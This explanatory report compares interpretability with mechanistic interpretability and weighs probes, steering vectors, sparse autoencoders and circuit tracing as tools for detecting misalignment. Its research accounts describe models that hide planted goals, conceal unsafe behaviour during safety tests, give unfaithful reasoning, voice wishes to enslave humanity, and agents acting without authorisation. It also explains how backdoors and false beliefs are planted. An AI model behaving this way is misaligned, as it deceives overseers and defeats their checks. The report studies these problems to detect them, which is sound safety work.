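# Interpretability and mechanistic interpretability: how they differ, and which methods have proved useful against misalignment

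## What is interpretability, and what is it expected to do about misalignment?

Interpretability is the study of what AI systems compute and why they behave as they do. The word also refers to a property of the systems, which Stanford HAI (the university's institute for human-centred AI) defines in its glossary entry *What is Interpretability?* as the degree to which people can understand how a system arrives at its decisions. The entry contrasts interpretable models with "black box" models, which are opaque even to experts. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are black boxes. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that tries to reverse-engineer their internal mechanisms, though researchers disagree about how much else the term covers.

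Much of the current interest comes from AI safety. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay of April 2025, Dario Amodei, who heads Claude's developer, Anthropic, described the long-run hope as a "brain scan" for AI, a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or to seek power. According to the essay, Anthropic's goal is that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". The problems that matter most to safety researchers are forms of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or shows behaviour that its developers did not intend and would reject.

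### How a language model produces an answer

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token. These lists pass through a stack of layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for working on model internals, describes two kinds of block in each layer. An attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block transforms the list at each position separately. Each block adds its result to the list it received, so the running total at any depth contains contributions from every earlier component. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks a likely one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

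A network's computation involves two sets of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are the multipliers that determine what each block does to its input. Training sets them, and they then stay the same across conversations. The activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a given input. The same weights produce different activations for a question about France and a question about Japan.

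Developers can inspect every one of these numbers, but they lack an account of what the numbers do, because no person wrote them. An automatic procedure adjusts the weights step by step until the model's predictions are good. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design this training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Amodei, borrowing a phrase from his co-founder Chris Olah, describes generative AI systems as "grown more than they are built". He contrasts them with ordinary software, such as a food delivery app that lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed it to.

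Examining the network's neurons (its individual units) one at a time does not help much either, because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, a pattern spread across many neurons.

A language model can learn procedures in training that nobody designed. For example, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out the steps. The researchers found several computations running in parallel, including one that roughly estimates the sum and another that works out the last digit, which combine to give 95. When they asked Claude how it had reached the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

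### The main families of method

Methods for studying a model differ in the access they require. A black-box method uses only inputs and outputs, including any reasoning the model writes down. A white-box method reads or changes the model's activations or weights, so only the developer can use it unless the weights are public.

The simplest black-box method is behavioural testing, in which testers give the model prompts and study its replies. These tests can be indirect. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), a study of deception detectors, cites earlier work by Pacchiardi and colleagues, who detected lies by asking the model unrelated follow-up questions. Testers can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before their answer. This is also a black-box method, because the chain of thought is text the model produces and may not match the computation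 behind it.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines attribution methods as those that estimate how much each input token contributes to a model's prediction. Some are black-box and others are white-box. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) classes two widely used tools, LIME and SHAP, as black-box because they analyse only input and output values. Gradient-based attribution is white-box because it works backwards through the weights to calculate how sensitive the output is to a small change in each part of the input.

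The remaining families are all white-box. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property, such as whether a reply is deceptive. Researchers collect activations from labelled examples and look for a direction that separates examples with the property from those without it. Zhang and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed because the information is present in the activations, even if the model does not use it.

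A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. They usually compute it by averaging the activations over prompts that elicit the behaviour and subtracting the average over prompts that elicit its opposite. Steering does not change the model's weights, so anyone running the model can turn the steering off.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Its training penalises errors in rebuilding the original activations, and also penalises total feature activity, which pushes it towards short descriptions. According to Zhang and colleagues, the dictionary is typically 16 to 128 times as large as the list of numbers it describes. Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labels, but a person or another AI model must then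 work out what each feature represents. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and guesses that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Researchers can also use features to steer a model's behaviour. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

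Circuit analysis looks for circuits, which are sets of connected model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude first activated features for the fact that Dallas is in Texas, and these fed into features for the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model was using Texas as an intermediate step. Tracing a circuit took a few hours of human effort even for prompts of a few dozen words, and the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation.

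Some newer tools feed activations into a language model that describes them in ordinary words. Huang and colleagues call these verbalisation methods and note that mainly expert auditors have used them so far.

### A probe and a steering vector in three numbers

Suppose a model had only three activations at some layer, instead of the thousands in a real model. Researchers record them during replies they know to be honest or deceptive. The activations average (1, 0, 2) for honest replies and (3, 0, 1) for deceptive ones. Subtracting the honest average from the deceptive one gives the direction (2, 0, −1). In this model, deception goes with a higher first number and a lower third one, while the second number has the same average in both kinds of reply.

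The probe scores an activation by multiplying it by the direction entry by entry and adding up the results, an operation called the dot product. A new reply with activation (2.5, 0, 1) scores 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 0 − 1 × 1 = 4. The two averages score 0 and 5, so a natural threshold is their midpoint, 2.5. The new reply scores above the threshold, so the probe flags it as deceptive.

| Activation | Numbers | Score |
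|---|---|---|
| Average honest reply | (1, 0, 2) | 0 |
| Average deceptive reply | (3, 0, 1) | 5 |
| New reply | (2.5, 0, 1) | 4 |
| New reply after steering | (0.5, 0, 2) | −1 |

Moustafa and colleagues call this recipe a "mass-mean probe" and include it among the seven types of probe they compare on real models. The direction captures whatever differs between the two sets of examples, including differences the researcher didn't intend. If every deceptive example happened to contain a negation, the probe might detect negation instead of deception. The same paper cites earlier work in which linear probes often failed when statements changed from affirmative to negated form.

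Steering uses the same direction. Subtracting (2, 0, −1) from the new activation leaves (0.5, 0, 2), which scores −1. This is lower than the average honest reply scores, so subtracting at full strength overshoots. Researchers therefore multiply the direction by a strength coefficient. Half strength would leave a score of 1.5 here, which is still under the threshold. The model then continues computing from the altered numbers. Subtracting a direction always lowers the score along it, so researchers have to check the model's later behaviour to tell whether it has become more honest.

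### Two cases of misalignment, and the limits of watching outputs

In the first case, misalignment arose as a side effect of training. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on one narrow task, writing code with security flaws. The retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary (2026), it also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. It said in some answers that AI should enslave humanity, and gave harmful or violent advice in others. The researchers found the effect in several models, but it remains unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to others.

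In the second case, Anthropic studied a version of Claude that was deliberately trained to pursue a hidden goal. The goal was to exploit the biases of reward models, the auxiliary systems that score a language model's replies during training. The model was reluctant to disclose this goal when asked directly. Researchers call this a planted behaviour, and they plant it so that they know the right answer when they test a detection method.

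Both cases come from experiments, but developers are also reporting problems with agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker described a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online (*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). The following month, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of agents "going rogue" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

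Exposing the insecure-code model required no white-box method. If one answer in five is misaligned, ten such questions will produce at least one bad answer about nine times in ten. If the rate is one in ten thousand, the same ten questions will produce one only about once in a thousand attempts, and a behaviour that appears only under particular conditions may never occur in a test at all. Testing itself can be such a condition. Moustafa and colleagues cite experiments in which models hid unsafe behaviour during safety evaluations, showed it in deployment, and continued this pattern after safety training. A model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so, is called evaluation awareness, and it weakens any conclusion that testers draw from good behaviour.

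Deception adds a further difficulty because a deceptive model's replies are themselves in doubt. Amodei compares questioning a model about its honesty to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, since the answer may be informative but nobody should rely on it. A model's written reasoning can mislead even when the model has no hidden goal. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for a cosine it could not easily compute, its chain of thought sometimes described a calculation, but their tools found no sign inside the model that the calculation had taken place.

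This is a reasonable case for examining a model's internals, but it does not establish that the available tools detect the right things. Probes can detect the wrong property, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the mechanisms its method displays may be artefacts of the method. White-box tools also have to compete with options that take less effort, such as asking the model better questions.

This report therefore counts a method as useful only if it detects or removes misalignment in a test where the truth is known, and does so better than a simpler baseline. A method can give insight without meeting this standard. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. Designing a better network would count as one of those goals, but it would not meet the standard. Anthropic's finding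 that Claude selects a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it would not meet it either. The researchers had set out to show the opposite, and they confirmed the result by suppressing the planned word "rabbit", after which the line ended in "habit" instead. The finding reveals something about how a language model works, but it has no bearing on whether the model is misaligned.

The hidden-goal experiment comes closer. Anthropic's tools revealed features connected with the planted goal, and the researchers knew the goal was there. Finding out whether the tools did better than a patient interviewer with the same amount of time requires comparing the two.

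## What makes interpretability mechanistic?

If one of Anthropic's tools did beat a patient interviewer, many people would call that a success for mechanistic interpretability, but whether they were right would depend on what they meant by the term. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", and researchers use the label for anything from a detailed circuit diagram to a simple classifier.

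### Four meanings of the term

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of "mechanistic interpretability":

- The narrow technical meaning covers research that explains a network's behaviour through its internal causal mechanisms.
- The broad technical meaning covers any research that describes a model's internals, including its activations or weights.
- The narrow cultural meaning covers any research by one community, which formed around Chris Olah's work and concerns about AI safety.
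- The broad cultural meaning covers all research on AI interpretability, especially the interpretability of language models.

The cultural meanings describe a paper's authors rather than its methods, which leads to odd classifications. For example, Neel Nanda's 2022 guide to the field classed activation patching as mechanistic. This technique copies activations from one run of a model into another to find which ones affect the output. The guide classed ROME as non-mechanistic, even though ROME uses activation patching to edit a model's factual knowledge. The researcher Jacob Andreas remarked that the difference seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

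The narrow technical meaning is the most precise of the four. In a causal model, a mechanism is a function that turns causes into effects, both of which are variables in the model. Suppose a network turns an input x into activations h, and then h into an output y. A behavioural test compares x with y without examining h. A probe relates h to some property of the input or output without changing h. A causal test changes h and measures the effect on y. Only the causal test can show that the model relies on h, so the narrow meaning excludes both behavioural testing and purely correlational work on internals.

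### Induction heads and the complete causal path

Saphra and Wiegreffe illustrate the narrow meaning with induction heads, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022. An attention head is one of several units that work side by side in an attention block. When a language model is given the text "ABABA", some heads search for an earlier copy of the last token, A. Other heads work with them to attend to the token that followed that earlier A, which is B. The model can then predict that B comes next.

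This account is mechanistic in the narrow technical sense because it names the components, describes what each does and explains how they interact to produce part of the prediction. Some researchers who study causality in neural networks, including Atticus Geiger and Aaron Mueller, have argued for a stricter definition, under which an explanation must cover a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads are only part of that path. A complete account would also have to explain how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating two-token pattern, and how attending to the earlier B leads it to predict another one. The stricter definition excludes most early work in the field, and few researchers have adopted it.

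In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) similarly require an explanation to trace a chain from cause to effect with no unexplained gaps. It must also be falsifiable, refer to things that really exist in the network, and concern the model itself rather than the larger system around it. They acknowledge that this last condition has a drawback. An agent's behaviour can depend on its tools, on repeated sampling or on other agents, so an explanation of the network alone may not account for what the agent does.

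Completeness would be valuable for safety because a partial account can show that some mechanism contributes to deception but cannot rule out others. But completeness is very hard to achieve, and the stricter definition would exclude even Anthropic's circuit tracing, which was far from complete.

### Testing an explanation with causal abstraction

An explanation that tracked every number in a network would be as hard to follow as the network. Causal abstraction is a theory of when one causal model is a faithful simplification of another. To apply it, researchers propose a simple algorithm and which activations hold each of its intermediate values. They then swap those activations between runs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

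Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. It might add a and b first, then c, or it might add b and c first, then a. Both procedures give the same answer for every input, so no behavioural test can distinguish them. To find out which one the network uses, researchers can run it on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 7). They then take the activations they believe hold a + b, which is 9 in the second run, and insert them into the first run. If they are right, the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. If those activations actually hold b + c, which is 12 in the second run, the output becomes 1 + 12 = 13. Getting the predicted answer across many pairs of inputs is good evidence for the proposed algorithm.

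Such evidence still does not prove that the algorithm is the only one that fits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found in experiments that the field's own criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also pass the causal tests on the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of the activations.

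How damaging this is depends on what an explanation is for. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should not expect a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study the same animal through its organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the true one. On this view, researchers should judge a description by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a more demanding standard, "explanatory faithfulness", which requires the intermediate steps of an explanation to closely match the model's activations at each layer.

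Williams and colleagues' standard is easier to apply to misalignment because researchers can compare a prediction with what the model then does. However, two explanations that make the same predictions for every tested input may differ on untested inputs, where a hidden behaviour could appear.

### From saliency maps to circuits

Researchers first used the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish a new kind of work from saliency maps, then the dominant interpretability method in computer vision. A saliency map highlights the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's decision. If a network labels a photograph "dog" and the map highlights the animal's head, a viewer may conclude that the network recognised the head.

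Researchers had begun to doubt such conclusions. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and made the saliency maps again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that reflects what the network learned should change a great deal. With some popular methods, the maps barely changed. They looked convincing because they traced edges in the photograph, which can be found from the image alone. Other methods passed, so the test discredited only some saliency methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the paper as one of several studies that had made saliency methods look less reliable by 2020.

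Olah, who was then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" that year, and he has since confirmed that he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed examining individual neurons and weights as early microscopists examined cells. It made three claims, which it described as deliberately speculative: features, which correspond to directions in a layer's activations, are the basic units of a network; weights connect these features into circuits; and similar features and circuits form in different models.

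Their main example was a family of neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The researchers generated images to activate these neurons as strongly as possible, and the images contained curves, as did photographs that activated the neurons strongly. When they rotated a photograph, the active detector gradually responded less and the detector for the next orientation responded more. They could trace in the weights how the network builds curve detectors from simpler line and curve detectors. They also set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

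These tests are far stronger evidence than a plausible picture, because each could have contradicted the hypothesis. But they took a great deal of work for one simple visual feature, and not every neuron responded to a single feature. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, researchers have 25 possible connections between meanings to examine.

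The project moved to language models after several of its members joined Anthropic. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defined mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to "reverse engineer the detailed computations" of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The paper compared this to turning a compiled program back into source code that a programmer can read.

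The comparison helped the term spread, but it did not settle which methods count as mechanistic. Reverse-engineering a network starts with inspecting its parts, and causal tests are not part of the definition. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, this ambiguity led researchers to call any inspection of a network's internals mechanistic.

### An older community with similar tools

By then, researchers in natural language processing had been studying the internals of language models for years. They had published focused analyses since about 2016 and started a dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018. They trained probes to find grammatical information in activations, studied which words a model attended to, and looked for neurons that tracked sentiment or syntax. They also carried out causal interventions, and two groups had used activation patching by 2020, although Nanda, in his guide, credited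 the technique to the 2022 paper that introduced ROME.

This community had also learned from its mistakes. Without careful controls, many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. A sufficiently flexible probe can learn the task from its own training examples, so its success may not show anything about the model. Researchers responded with control experiments and simpler probes. The problem applies equally to probes for deception and resembles the one Adebayo and colleagues found with saliency maps.

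Many members of the newer community came from outside language processing, and some from outside machine learning. They took up the subject because of arguments that advanced AI could threaten human existence. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their findings on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the wider AI alignment community opposed publication because they thought it might speed up dangerous AI development. Many language-processing researchers didn't know about this work. When the newcomers began publishing at academic conferences, established researchers complained that they were reinventing old methods. Yonatan Belinkov, a co-founder of BlackboxNLP, said that one paper had ignored about five years of relevant research.

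In his history of the field, Amodei instead describes Olah as one of the first people to attempt a systematic programme for studying the inside of neural networks, though he acknowledges that his view reflects what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Saphra and Wiegreffe, whose background is in the older community, agree that the approach was new in computer vision but argue that it continued existing work in language processing. The dates of the earlier probes and interventions support that argument.

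The boundary has since become less clear. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that funding and student interest encouraged established researchers to adopt the newer label. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) observes that researchers now often class probing as mechanistic, though probing is much older than the term. Gradient-based attribution, which Olah wanted to distinguish from his own approach, has also returned as a tool for mechanistic work.

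### Defining the field by its question

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish mechanistic interpretability by the question researchers are trying to answer. Some interpretability researchers build models that people can understand from the start, such as small decision trees. Others use attribution methods to explain why a model made a particular decision. Mechanistic interpretability researchers ask how a model solves a general class of problems.

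Their review mentions a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 gives 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12. The network instead learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. A saliency map for one sum would show that both numbers mattered, but not the method the network used for every sum.

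In their review, Sharkey and colleagues divide mechanistic interpretability into two approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers start with the network, divide it into parts, propose what each part does and test the proposals. In concept-based work, researchers start with a human idea, such as deception, and look for activations that correspond to it. Sharkey and colleagues count probes, a concept-based method, as mechanistic, so their definition is wider than the narrow technical one. They also warn that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

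An investigator who uses a concept-based method to detect misalignment has to know what to look for. Reverse engineering could in principle reveal an aim that nobody had thought of, which is a large part of its appeal to safety researchers.

### A philosophical account of mechanism

Philosophers of science had a theory of mechanistic explanation long before anyone applied the word "mechanistic" to neural networks. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook draw on how biologists explain living things. In their account, a mechanistic explanation describes a system's functional organisation, meaning its relevant parts, what they do and how they work together to produce a behaviour.

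To reach such an explanation, researchers break a capacity into smaller functions (decomposition), assign each function to a part of the system (localisation), and rebuild the system from what they have learned (recomposition). The curve-detector study included all three. It traced a circuit of about 50,000 parameters across five layers, and the hand-built replacement served as the recomposition.

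Kästner and Crook contrast this with the usual practice in explainable AI, where developers choose a separate tool for each audience and situation. To show what that practice misses, they use the image model CLIP, which classified an apple as a phone when researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. A map of which parts of the image affected the classification would highlight the label, but would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both pictures and written words, which explained the mistake and made it possible to predict similar ones.

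Kästner and Crook argue that safety requires knowledge that extends to new situations, because testers cannot try every input. The CLIP case supports this, although it involves a classification error rather than a hidden aim. They also accept that mechanistic research takes more time, labour and money than applying an existing tool, and may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high.

Behaviour still matters when researchers study a model's internals. Williams and colleagues point out that a part's role becomes clear only through its effect on the whole system's behaviour. Careful behavioural experiments, such as finding unusual inputs on which a model fails, can also help researchers decide between possible mechanisms.

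### Two research programmes

The table below compares interpretability research in general with mechanistic interpretability in the narrow technical sense.

| | Interpretability in general | Mechanistic interpretability (narrow) |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Make a model or its decisions understandable to users, regulators or researchers | Explain how a trained network's parts produce its behaviour |
| Typical question | Why did the model refuse this loan? | How does the model decide which loans to refuse? |
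| Accepted evidence | Varies: accurate prediction, measured influence of inputs, better decisions by users | Changes to internal components that have the predicted effects |
| Community | Explainable-AI, computer-vision and language-processing researchers | At first Olah's collaborators and AI safety researchers, later many academics |
| Expected route to safety | People can check decisions, challenge them and choose better models | Researchers can explain known failures, find unknown ones and predict behaviour on new inputs |

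General interpretability has had practical successes without reverse engineering. Kästner and Crook cite evidence that LIME, a black-box attribution tool, helps people judge which of two classifiers is better. With other methods, people can learn what would have to change for an algorithm to reach a different decision about them. These tools help when the worry is that a model is unreliable or unfair, but they are less useful against a model that behaves well under examination and badly elsewhere, because they explain decisions that people have already seen.

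Mechanistic researchers hope to fill that gap. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* suggests that reverse engineering, if it succeeds, could provide a more systematic way to explain current safety problems, identify new ones, and perhaps anticipate problems in models that do not exist yet. Stephen Casper judges interpretability tools by their value for practical engineering tasks, and would apply that standard to either programme.

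### Which methods count as mechanistic?

Several of the methods that researchers use to look for misalignment count as mechanistic under the broad technical meaning but not the narrow one. The table shows whether typical uses of seven methods fit each meaning.

| Method | Narrow technical meaning | Broad technical meaning | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | No | Doubtful | It uses the weights but describes the importance of inputs |
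| Linear probe | Not by itself | Yes | It shows that information is present, not that the model uses it |
| Steering vector | Partly | Yes | It changes behaviour but leaves the normal mechanism unexplained |
| SAE feature | Not by itself | Yes | It describes an activation pattern whose role still needs a causal test |
| Circuit | Yes, if interventions confirm it | Yes | It describes how parts interact to produce an output |
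| Activation-to-text tool | Not by itself | Yes | Its description of the activations is a hypothesis |
| Chain-of-thought reading | No | No | It uses only text that the model has written |

Saliency maps may not count as mechanistic under the broad meaning, because they are calculated using the model's internals but describe its input. The same mathematics can estimate the importance of an attention head or a neuron, in which case the result does describe internals. Reading a chain of thought is not mechanistic under either meaning. Ayonrinde and Jaburi class it as an explanation of the whole system rather than of the model.

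Further experiments can change whether probes, SAE features and activation-to-text tools count as mechanistic under the narrow definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for deciding when a pattern of activations represents some property. To represent deception, for example, a pattern must first carry information about deception, which is the only criterion a successful probe can establish on its own. The model must also use that information, so removing it should impair whatever the model does with it. Finally, the pattern must be able to misrepresent, so inserting it during an honest reply should make the model more likely to treat the reply as deceptive.

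Even a pattern that met all three could leave an auditor uncertain. The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* reports Chalmers's argument that knowing which concepts are active in a model does not reveal the model's attitude to them. If the concept of war is active, the model may believe a war is happening or be trying to start one. Similarly, a deception feature could be active because the model is lying or because it is reading a novel about a liar.

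Steering vectors are the hardest case to classify. Adding one is an intervention, so a reliable change in behaviour is causal evidence. But a steering vector can suppress a behaviour without revealing how the model normally produces it, just as a drug can lower a fever without revealing its cause. That may be enough if the goal is only to remove the behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the underlying aim is gone.

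Circuits are the only method in the table that clearly counts as mechanistic under both meanings, and most circuits would still fail the requirement for a complete path from input to output. The choice of meaning matters most for probes, steering vectors, SAE features and activation-to-text tools. Once the tools exist, these are also among the white-box methods that need the fewest resources to apply to a large model.

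The choice of definition therefore affects who gets credit for a result. Suppose a linear probe detects a model's lies more reliably than someone reading its transcripts. Under the broad technical meaning, this is a success for mechanistic interpretability. Under the narrow technical meaning, the credit goes to a trained classifier, a technique that language-processing researchers were using before the term "mechanistic interpretability" existed. Under the narrow cultural meaning, the answer depends on who ran the experiment. The probe works equally well under every definition, but the label can affect funding. A funder who hears that mechanistic interpretability has caught a lying model might pay for years of circuit research, when the result only showed that probes deserve more work.

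Likewise, a probe's failure on new kinds of deception is poor evidence against reverse engineering, since nobody reverse-engineered anything to build the probe. Some developers have begun to describe their work differently. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, now calls its new work broader than mechanistic interpretability.

It is safer to credit the particular method and record what it depended on. If investigators find a hidden goal by searching through SAE features, the SAE deserves credit for whatever it added beyond a search of the model's outputs. If they then confirm the goal by asking the model about it, the questioning deserves some credit too. Circuit tracing deserves credit only if it gave the investigators something that the less laborious methods had not.

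## How can a claim of usefulness be tested?

Measuring what a method adds requires comparing it with the alternatives, which interpretability researchers have often not done. Casper, Li and colleagues observed in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) that most papers on interpretability tools used ad hoc evaluations instead of a shared benchmark. When researchers design both a tool and its test, the tool may do well only because the test suits it.

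### Judging tools by engineering tasks

Stephen Casper argued for a common standard in *EIS II*, a 2023 blog post. He imagined two researchers trying to fix a real failure from 2015, when users found that a Google image-recognition service often misclassified Black people as gorillas. Alice, an expert in mechanistic interpretability, identifies neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces, and publishes a detailed hypothesis with five types of evidence. When another researcher edits the model as her hypothesis suggests, it starts classifying many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contains very few Black people and suggests retraining the model on more representative data. This mostly fixes the problem.

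Casper concluded that engineers should judge all kinds of solution by the same standard. Alice's work might lead to something useful later, but Bob solved the problem. One reader replied that a young technology may deserve a more lenient standard, since early electric cars were worse than petrol cars in every respect except their theoretical promise. That is a good reason to keep funding Alice's research, but not to rely on her tool while Bob's approach works better.

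The parable is invented, so it can't show how often the simple approach wins. Casper, Li and colleagues collected evidence by planting trojans, which are bugs deliberately built into a network so that a trigger in the input causes a particular wrong output. They put 12 trojans into an image classifier by altering a small fraction of its training images. Afterwards, the network nearly always labelled a photograph with a smiley emoji pasted into it as a bullfrog, and it labelled about 31% of photographs containing a fork as cicadas.

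The researchers then tried 16 attribution tools, including saliency methods. They made the task easy by supplying photographs that already contained the trigger, and measured how closely each tool's map matched the trigger's location. Most of the tools had trouble beating an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in a picture without using the network. Tools that generate new images to provoke a chosen answer were more practical for finding the bugs because they don't require an example of the trigger, but they still left a lot of room for improvement.

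Casper and colleagues warned that finding trojans is not a sufficient measure of a tool's value. They also noted that networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, which could make trojans easier to find than ordinary faults.

### The parts of a fair test

Planting a fault gives researchers a known right answer, but a fair test must also meet four other conditions.

The investigators must not know which behaviour was planted in the model, because someone who expects a particular answer can read it into ambiguous evidence. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) split the test between two language models. An investigator that was not told the planted behaviour read a tool's output and wrote a hypothesis. A judge that was told the behaviour then graded the hypothesis from 1 to 5.

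The investigators also need to compare the tool with a baseline, which is the simplest alternative, and give both the same resources. If the person with the tool has ten hours and the person without it has two, the test also measures the effect of the eight extra hours. When both people have equal time, skill and access to the model, the difference between their results is the tool's uplift.

Researchers also have to count false alarms. An auditor who reported a hidden goal in every model would find every planted goal, so a fair test includes models or replies with nothing wrong.

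Finally, methods that change a model need a check for side effects. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then behaved worse in tests, which suggested that it had previously behaved well because it recognised the tests. But the vector might also have included concepts related to misalignment, so the steering could have caused the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened, but considers it important to rule out. One way to check is to steer with unrelated vectors of the same size and see whether behaviour changes as much.

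### Three grades of success

A method that does well in such a test can earn one of three grades:

- It works at all, meaning that it detects or removes a behaviour that researchers planted.
- It beats the simplest alternative with the same resources.
- It works on behaviour that nobody planted.

A method counts as useful only if it beats the simplest alternative. Success is more valuable on behaviour that researchers did not plant in the model, because developers mainly worry about misalignment that arises by accident. It is also harder to demonstrate, because researchers don't know the answer in advance and have to establish it some other way. They still need to compare the method with a baseline, since someone reading the transcripts might have noticed the same fault sooner.

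### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can do very well in a laboratory test and still produce mostly false alarms in use. Suppose it catches 95% of bad replies and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. The table compares its results in a test with equal numbers of each and in a deployment where 100 of 1,000,000 replies are bad.

| | Balanced test | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Bad replies | 100 | 100 |
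| Good replies | 100 | 999,900 |
| Bad replies caught | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | 1 | 9,999 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 99% | 0.94% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but its alarms become unreliable in deployment because good replies are so common that even 1% of them far outnumber the bad ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one good reply in 10,500, and a test with 100 good replies is too small to measure a rate that low.

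Whether the detector is still useful depends on what the developer does with the alarms. Blocking every flagged reply would block about 105 good replies for each bad one. But staff with time to read 10,094 replies could read the flagged ones, which contain 95 bad replies, whereas a random selection of the same size would contain about one. The relevant baseline is then another way of choosing 10,094 replies, such as asking a cheap language model to pick out suspicious text.

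### How researchers plant a behaviour

Researchers call a model with a planted behaviour a model organism, by analogy with the species biologists study in the laboratory. To make one, they usually fine-tune, or further train, a finished chat model in one of two ways.

In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers train the model on invented documents that describe or imply the behaviour. To plant false beliefs about baking, for example, they might generate articles that treat 450 degrees as the correct temperature for a cake. The model learns the claim and repeats it to users, even though it never sees an example of itself giving this advice. The other technique is to train the model on demonstrations, conversations in which an assistant already behaves in the intended way. To plant a preference for Italian food, researchers would pair requests for dinner ideas with replies that recommend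 Italian dishes.

In both cases the fine-tuning is usually narrow, with nearly all the data concerning the planted behaviour. Real misalignment is unlikely to arise this way, because a commercial model learns from huge and varied datasets, and any bad tendency it picks up is one of many things it learns.

### Traces of the planting

The difference matters because narrow fine-tuning can make a behaviour much too easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran each model with a planted behaviour, and its original version, on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. They recorded the activations for the first five tokens of each sample and averaged the difference between the two models. The text was unrelated to the planted behaviour, yet the averaged difference revealed what the fine-tuning had been about.

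The researchers interpreted the difference by translating it into related words and, separately, by adding it to the model's activations as a steering vector. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". When asked for a joke, the steered model wrote about high-growth stocks.

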